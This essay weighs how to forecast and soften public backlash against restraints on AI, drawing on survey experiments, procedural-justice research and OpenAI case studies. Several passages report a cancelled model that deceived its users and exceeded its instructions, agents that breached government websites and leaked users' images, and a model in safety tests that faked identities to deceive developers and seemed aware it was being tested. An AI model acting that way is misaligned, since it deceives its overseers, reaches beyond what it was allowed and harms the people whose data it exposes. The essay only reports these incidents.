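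If the local votes on data centres count, the backlash arrived much sooner than the 20-year limit. Some people who discussed the poll expected anger about lost jobs and disgust at lifelike machines, and several expected the issue to divide the parties. Voters in 2026 instead opposed data centres because of electricity bills and water, in both Republican and Democratic areas. The forecasters correctly expected a reaction but were mostly wrong about its cause, which a company would have needed to know to prevent the backlash.

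Leicht's warning that opponents would call the safety movement a paid influence campaign was more specific, and it came closer to what happened.

### Testing the reaction first

Because people predict reactions so badly, a planner may do better to measure one on a small scale. The break-even calculation shows what such a test is worth. Suppose the gain is still 10 and the loss from a reaction 25, and the chance of a reaction is equally likely to be 20 or 60 per cent. Acting would gain 5 on average in the first case and lose 5 in the second, so acting without knowing which applies gains nothing on average. A perfect test would let the planner act only in the first case, for an average gain of 2.5. The test is therefore worth up to 2.5, and an imperfect one is worth less.

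In a survey experiment, the planner writes the announcement as it would appear in the news and the account opponents would probably give of it. Some participants read one, some read both, and a control group reads something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same questions about the target, the restrainer and the cause, because opinions of the three can change separately. Jack Smith's video, for example, lowered Trump supporters' opinion of Smith without changing their support for Trump. The planner should question the same people again some weeks later.

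*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that testing works better than theory. It covers all 146 experiments that left-leaning American campaigns ran on one testing platform in 2018 and 2020, which included 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 people. Because the archive was complete, selection bias could not distort the results.

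The average advertisement changed voting intentions by 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points, depending on the election. Common theories of what persuades voters, including the idea that pushy advertisements put people off, explained little of why some advertisements worked better than others. Features that predicted success in 2018 did not predict it in 2020. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that campaigns should spend over 10 per cent of their media budget on testing. Several of the researchers worked for the company that sells the tests, but the finding that theories predict poorly doesn't depend on the spending estimate.

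Small tests can reliably detect only large reactions. If 1,000 people read each version and about half of them support the restraint, the test can't reliably detect a difference of less than about 6 points. Reliably detecting a difference of 1 point would take about 39,000 readers per version. A small test can therefore rule out a severe backlash, but it can't show which of two similar announcements would get more support.

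Asking people whether an announcement would make them more likely to support the target can also produce the same misleading answers as the Trump polls. The counterfactual format reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Ratings can mislead too. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, participants rated several COVID-19 messages as more persuasive than a standard one. But when the researchers showed different messages to different people, none of the four they tested consistently beat the standard message. One that had seemed to work stopped working about two weeks later, perhaps because the first result was a fluke or because people's views of the pandemic had settled.

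AI models can give a quick first forecast. Vivalt found that forecasts tended to be more accurate when the study plan was longer, so it is worth describing an intervention to the model in detail. A planner worried about backlash should ask for the worst plausible result as well as the average. But *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* warns that simulated participants are an unreliable replacement for real ones, so planners should use the model's answers to choose which announcements to test first.

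Survey experiments measure what people think of an intervention, but not whether anyone will organise against it. No survey of the public would have predicted the removal of Iowa's judges, for example, because it depended on six contributions.

### Who can reverse the decision

Patashnik argues that sustained opposition to a policy needs motives, means and opportunities. People must believe they are losing something important, have the money or organisation to fight, and have a way to challenge the policy, such as through a court, a legislature or a sympathetic official. His case studies include reforms that drew no backlash, such as the deregulation of air traffic control and the bailout of American savings and loan associations, so his theory isn't based only on famous failures.

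SoRelle objects that Patashnik defines backlash so broadly that it includes ordinary lobbying by people with money at stake. She would reserve the term for reactions to a loss of status. In North Carolina, conservatives organised against protections for transgender people that cost them nothing directly. A forecaster should therefore ask who will feel they have lost status as well as who will lose money.

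The theory can serve as a checklist for each group that might reverse a decision. OpenAI's directors could have filled it in before they dismissed Altman:

| Who | Motive | Means | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Loyalty, equity, fear of collapse | Leaving together | The board needed them to keep working |
| Microsoft | Its 49 per cent stake | Money, computers, job offers | OpenAI depended on its support |
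| Mira Murati | Doubts about how the board had acted | Authority as interim chief executive | The board needed her to make the decision look legitimate |
| ChatGPT's users | Worry about the service | Cancelling subscriptions | Little influence over the board |

The first three rows describe people whose cooperation the directors needed. The directors seem to have been thinking mainly about Altman. Sutskever testified that he didn't send Altman the memo because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Secrecy dealt with that danger but prevented the directors from finding out what the people they needed would do.

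This table is easier to fill in now than it would have been at the time, and no study has tested whether such a checklist improves forecasts. Still, it takes little time to make and can help identify cases where strong feelings are unlikely to change the outcome. In February 2026, for example, GPT-4o's remaining users had plenty of motive but little means of forcing OpenAI to reverse its decision.

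### What to watch in the first days

A planner needs measurements from before the intervention to tell whether anything has changed. In 2022 Social Change Lab had YouGov survey about 2,000 people on 29 March, before a wave of disruptive climate protests in Britain, and repeat the survey on 9 and 19 April. Support for climate policies did not fall below its March level.

The loudest signs of a backfire are often the least informative. To take invented figures, suppose the chance of a backfire is 10 per cent, and sign-ups for the target surge in 90 per cent of backfires but also in 60 per cent of other cases. A surge then raises the chance only to about 14 per cent. If a senior figure on the restrainer's side publicly defects in 60 per cent of backfires but in only 10 per cent of other cases, such a defection raises the chance from 10 to 40 per cent. The data on uprisings also suggest that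 defections matter more than noisier signs.

The planner should write down in advance what would count as trouble, because people who have just made a controversial decision have a motive to explain away bad news, and frightened ones may retreat at the first angry headline. A regulator that suspends a popular chatbot might use thresholds like these, which are illustrations and not tested values:

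| Sign | When to check | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minister or senior official opposes the suspension | Daily for the first week | One | Brief the others and publish the evidence that day |
| Searches for VPNs | After three weeks | Still double the earlier average | Check whether people are evading the rule or only curious |
| Support for the regulator in a repeated survey of 1,000 people | After a week and a month | Down 6 points both times | Find out which part of the decision people object to |
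| Money for a campaign against the regulator | Monthly for a year | Any large donor | Identify who the campaign is trying to reach |

There is a delay before acting on searches because interest faded quickly after Italy's ban on ChatGPT and the boycott of Goya. The campaign row covers a whole year because organised opposition develops slowly.

Planners can also improve the next forecast by keeping a record of every intervention, including those that nobody noticed. For each one they should write down the chance of a backfire and a date for judging the result. The forecast's score is the squared difference between that chance and the result, counted as 1 for a backfire and 0 for anything else, so a lower average is better. A forecast of 10 per cent scores 0.01 if there is no backfire and 0.81 if there is one. After a few dozen cases, an organisation would have its own base rate, which wouldn't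 depend on which cases reached the news.

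## Restraint that provokes less reaction

A planner who expects a bad reaction can often change the intervention instead of dropping it. OpenAI misjudged the reaction to dismissing Sam Altman and to withdrawing GPT-4o, but it cancelled another model in September 2026 without having to back down.

### The model that OpenAI cancelled

According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and tended to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

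The reaction was mild. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gave OpenAI credit for the decision, though Jackson thought a company should not be the one making it. He reported that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic, and he expected others to call the announcement a publicity stunt. He was writing the day after the announcement, too early to see a slower reaction, but OpenAI did not reverse the decision. According to Jackson, it planned to keep using the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the safety failings.

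The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra most likely caused little reaction because the public lost nothing it already had. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before. There was little to provoke reactance, since few people would have felt entitled to a model they had never used. GPT-4o's first withdrawal is a closer comparison than Altman's dismissal because it also involved OpenAI removing a model, and users who had been talking to GPT-4o for more than a year protested.

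In 2023 the directors acted against their own chief executive, who had friends on the staff and at Microsoft. In 2026 the company's leaders were restraining their own product, and they had prepared people for it. In August OpenAI had paused some of its work on Astra. Axios' article *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first time a leading AI company had publicly slowed a model because of cybersecurity fears. TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* reports that Altman then wrote that "caution is warranted". Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling the idea of "racing forward at all costs" absurd.

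Jain also gave a specific reason, which the 2023 board never did, and recent events made it believable. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that OpenAI had admitted that its agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and American government websites, and had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. But OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it, so it is unclear whether the company would have explained itself unprompted.

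The reason for withholding the model, that it deceived the people it worked for, may also have made people want it less. Calling a product too powerful to release can advertise it, which is why people suspect such announcements of being hype.

### Notice, reasons and fair procedure

Research on procedural justice suggests that people accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they think the process was fair, which supports giving them notice and reasons. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago and questioned about half of them again a year later. Those who thought the police and courts acted fairly were more likely to see them as legitimate, and people who saw them as legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law. Fear of punishment mattered less. In Tyler's account, a fair authority listens to people before deciding,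 applies its rules consistently, treats people with respect and has motives they can trust.

Critics object that most of this evidence is correlational. People who already trust the police may judge the same treatment to be fairer. The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in a 2017 review that researchers had not shown that treating people more fairly makes them more law-abiding. Experiments on attitudes also conflict. In Queensland, Australia, drivers stopped for breath tests thought better of the police when officers followed a courteous script that explained the test. When Scottish police tried a similar approach, drivers who received it were less satisfied and trusted the police less.

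The psychologist Linda Skitka raises an objection that matters more in political disputes. People with a strong moral conviction about an outcome tend to judge the process by whether it produced that outcome. In 2000, Skitka and a colleague surveyed Americans before and after federal agents seized Elián González, a Cuban boy at the centre of a custody dispute. People's moral convictions about where he belonged predicted their later judgments of the process better than their earlier opinions of its fairness did.

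Fair procedure is therefore more likely to win over undecided onlookers than a target's committed supporters. That may be enough when the undecided include people whose cooperation the restrainer needs, such as an interim chief executive who wants help explaining to staff why the decision was justified.

The content of the reasons also matters. The employees' letter, quoted in the law firm Foley & Lardner's analysis of Altman's dismissal, said the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with" its mission. So the staff did hear one reason, which was that the board could accept employees losing their jobs. Anyone imposing a restraint should first test the explanation on people like those who will hear it.

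Giving notice and publishing reasons also have drawbacks. Notice gives opponents a date to organise around, and it did not quieten the campaign to save GPT-4o. Published reasons give the target something to dispute in court. Those with weak reasons for a restraint may do better in the short run by saying little, but this is a good argument for finding better reasons or not acting.

### The people who can reverse the decision

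Foley & Lardner's analysis distinguishes legal control from actual power. OpenAI's board told Microsoft about Altman's dismissal only minutes before it told the public. It also acted while investors were preparing to buy employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation. The dismissal derailed that sale, and Altman's return revived it. If the board had waited until the sale was over, employees would have had less to lose by accepting his removal.

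The firm recommends hiring outside lawyers, bankers and public relations advisers before a decision of this size. That recommendation should carry somewhat less weight because the firm sells such advice and wrote before WilmerHale had reported on the dismissal. Its account of the timing is more useful, because a board can check for itself what its staff and investors expect in the coming weeks.

Consulting people risks a leak. Suppose each person consulted has a 5 per cent chance of warning the target. If the board consults 3 people, the chance that at least one warns the target is 14 per cent, and if it consults 15, the chance is 54 per cent. The board should therefore approach the few people who could reverse the decision and leave out those whose support would be welcome but isn't needed. In OpenAI's case that meant Mira Murati, whom the directors approached but misjudged, and Microsoft,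 which they left until the end. Microsoft might not have kept the secret, but it would have been very useful for the directors to learn that it would oppose them.

### Substitutes and speed

Several kinds of evidence suggest that people react less angrily to a restriction when they have a substitute. The Miami women who could keep their usual brand of detergent had a higher opinion of the phosphate-free kind than those who could not. OpenAI was able to retire GPT-4o once most users had spent months with newer models. None of this evidence is conclusive, since nobody has randomly given some users of a restricted product a substitute and others none.

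A company can also offer compensation. GPT-6 Astra's launch irritated paying ChatGPT users, who could not tell when they would get access and saw influencers using the model first. OpenAI offered them "banked resets" for each day they waited, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Resets presumably restore a used-up allowance. It is not known whether they reduced the anger, but such an offer costs little, and a company can test it on some users first.

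A substitute may carry the risk that the restraint was meant to remove. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model users still had. Jackson reports that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, for example by creating fake identities to deceive developers. It often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. Still, users stayed calm partly because they had access to a model with some of the same faults as the cancelled one.

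The evidence on how quickly to impose a restriction is mixed. China's sudden block on Instagram drove many people to VPNs, which favours acting gradually. But people resist a new rule most before it takes effect, so a long lead-up may only prolong the period of strongest resistance.

A trial is one way round this, because people experience the rule before they decide on it. In 2006 Stockholm charged drivers to enter and leave the city centre for about seven months, then stopped charging and held a referendum. Polls beforehand had shown more opposition than support, but a narrow majority of the city's voters chose to keep the charge. Neighbouring towns that held their own votes mostly opposed it, so experience of the charge did not win over everyone who had to pay it. A trial needs a restraint that can safely be lifted and reimposed, such as a rule on how companies use a chatbot. It does not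 suit a decision to withhold a model's weights, because publishing them is irreversible.

### Courts, legislatures, agencies and companies

Some legal scholars argue that courts provoke more backlash than legislatures because judges are more willing to defy public opinion. In *Policy Backlash*, Barclay and Flores (2017) tested this using same-sex marriage in the United States. They combined national polls with census data to estimate support for it in every state and the District of Columbia from 1992 to 2015, then estimated how support within a state changed after different kinds of legal decision.

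| Event in a state | Estimated change in support for same-sex marriage |
|---|---|
| Highest court backs marriage or civil unions | Down 1.89 points that year |
| Legislature passes marriage or civil unions | Up 5.10 points that year |
| Constitutional ban on same-sex marriage passes | Down 3.41 points that year |
| Each year that same-sex marriage remains legal | Up 1.18 points |
| Each year that a constitutional ban remains in force | Up 0.26 points |

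The fall after a court ruling is barely distinguishable from zero, with a plausible range from no change to about 3.8 points. The polls behind these estimates averaged 6,224 people a year, or about 120 per state, so a change of under 2 points is hard to measure. If the estimates are right, the yearly gain offsets the fall within two years.

The rise in support after a legislature acts is much clearer, but the law may not have caused it. Legislators tend to pass such laws when voters are already moving in that direction, and Barclay and Flores treat the one-year changes as including the effects of the campaigns that led to each law. The experiment by Bishin and colleagues avoids this problem, so it is the better test of whether the venue itself angers people. It found that neither a court's decision nor a legislature's reduced support. Together, the studies suggest that using a court reduces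 public support only slightly and briefly.

The venue has more effect on who can undo the decision. Iowa's judges had to face voters, and one governor could veto SB 1047. The Pentagon could quickly designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, but a judge suspended most of the measures within a month. A statute takes longer to pass, as California's second attempt showed, but is usually harder to undo.

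No study seems to have compared the backlash when a company restrains its own product with the backlash when a government restrains it. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that people tolerate a company limiting its own product. In response to Jackson's article, one reader said that only a model's creator can decide not to release it.

Jackson objects that the company can reverse a decision it made voluntarily. Companies gain financially from having the best model on the market, and a rival may take advantage of any delay. He wants governments to assess models before release. Such a system would bind every company but also give them a common opponent, and the industry already has super PACs to fight rules of this kind. A regulator might provoke less reaction by first requiring what the more cautious companies already do, but the rules would then be no stricter than those companies'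 own standards.

### Messengers the other side trusts

A target's supporters may turn on the messenger, as Trump's did on Jack Smith, but they may find it harder to dismiss someone from their own side. The political scientist Adam Berinsky tested denials of the false rumour that Barack Obama's health reform would set up "death panels" to decide who got care. The most effective came from a Republican, who had nothing to gain by defending the reform.

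Correcting a rumour is easier than persuading people to accept the punishment of someone they admire, so trusted messengers may have less effect on reactions to restraint. Messengers can also lose the trust that made them useful. Liz Cheney, a conservative Republican congresswoman, helped lead the House investigation into the Capitol riot, and in August 2022 she lost her party's primary in Wyoming by more than 30 points. Other Republicans who might have spoken up could see what had happened to her.

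For AI rules, the equivalent might be an engineer or an investor who wants the industry to succeed. Altman and Pachocki filled this role when they argued for caution, though their jobs also depend on OpenAI's success. The messenger has to believe the message. If a campaign secretly pays someone to deliver it, opponents who find out will have a more compelling story than the campaign's own.

### Distance from violence

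Rejecting violence has stronger evidence behind it than most of these choices, because Wasow's voting data and the experiments on radical flanks both show that violent protesters lose support. There is much less evidence that condemning violence protects the people who condemn it. In the American experiment by Dasch and colleagues, a peaceful group that had split from a violent one did not clearly benefit.

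Condemning violence still takes little effort, and a group that stays silent lets its opponents explain the silence for it. Organisational distance takes more work. A group can publish rules against violence, remove people who break them, and avoid sharing staff or money with groups that tolerate it. Shared funding matters because, as Anton Leicht pointed out, the public may not distinguish between organisations with the same donors.

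Strict rules can also do harm. The man accused of attacking Altman's home stopped posting on Stop AI's forum after a warning about its rules on violence. A ban protects a group's reputation, but it may also cut someone off from the only people who could argue him out of violence. Besides banning people, a group could have moderators report threats to the police and speak privately to anyone who seems to be in distress.

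### When managing outrage becomes concealment

Much of this advice resembles the censors' tactics that Brian Martin listed, such as kinder descriptions and official channels. A government could choose its messenger and venue carefully and still impose an unjust ban.

The philosopher Sissela Bok's test for lies, whether one could defend them openly to the people they affect, also works for methods of restraint. A regulator can tell users that it arranged a substitute so they would be less upset, but it can't comfortably tell them that it announced the ban late on a Friday so they wouldn't notice. Foley & Lardner calls Friday announcements a common public relations tactic and notes that OpenAI's board used one in 2023. That announcement drew wide attention because it came on a slow news day just before a holiday week.

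Bok's test leaves room for temporary secrecy. A board can later defend having spoken privately to its largest investor before dismissing a chief executive if it then explains the dismissal, but it would struggle to defend hiding its reasons permanently. Jackson criticises OpenAI for apparently waiting weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. The delay may have spared the company some early embarrassment, but it gave critics a second complaint.

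Fair procedure can make people content with a bad decision, which is why the psychologist Robert MacCoun called it a double-edged sword. People may stop objecting after a polite hearing even if nobody meant to act on what they said. The safeguard is to check whether hearings change decisions. If a regulator consults on 20 rules and alters none of them, the consultations may be for show, although the first drafts may also have been very good.

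People who wrongly restrain something will usually believe they are right and use these methods sincerely. Stating the reasons openly and offering a real chance of appeal let other people find the mistake, though they also make the restraint easier to defeat.

### Who pays for waiting

The opposite objection is that attention to backlash gives people an excuse to do nothing. In 2015, as the US Supreme Court considered whether to legalise same-sex marriage nationwide, some commentators urged it to go slowly for fear of a public reaction. Bishin and colleagues, writing in Good Authority, noted that Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a liberal justice, had cited the history of the abortion fight to illustrate the same concern. They compared such advice to that of the Alabama clergy who told black Americans to wait for the courts instead of marching. Martin Luther King wrote his letter from Birmingham jail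 in reply to those clergy.

The estimates by Barclay and Flores give a rough idea of how much public support campaigners could forgo by waiting. If a state's campaigners could win in court now or in the legislature five years later, waiting would avoid a one-year fall of 1.89 points in support but give up five yearly gains of 1.18 points, or 5.9 points in total. That probably overstates the loss, since states that legalised same-sex marriage early may have been warming to it faster anyway. The calculation also leaves out the main harm of waiting, which is that couples could not marry for five years.

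Only part of this argument applies to AI safety. Support for gay marriage was rising in every state, so reformers could expect a ruling to become more secure once it had survived its first year. Nobody knows whether support for AI restrictions will rise too. Gay marriage also gave people a freedom, while restrictions on AI take something away and will leave some people worse off. On the other hand, a regulator that delays a rule to avoid a fight leaves people exposed to harm in the meantime. Some of that harm can't be undone, as when OpenAI's agents leaked 53 ChatGPT users' images.

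Planners who decide to wait should say who the delay will harm and when they will reconsider, because a delay without a review date easily becomes permanent. Martin Luther King Jr. took reactions seriously. He and other civil rights leaders counted on the Birmingham police to overreact, and trained marchers not to hit back.
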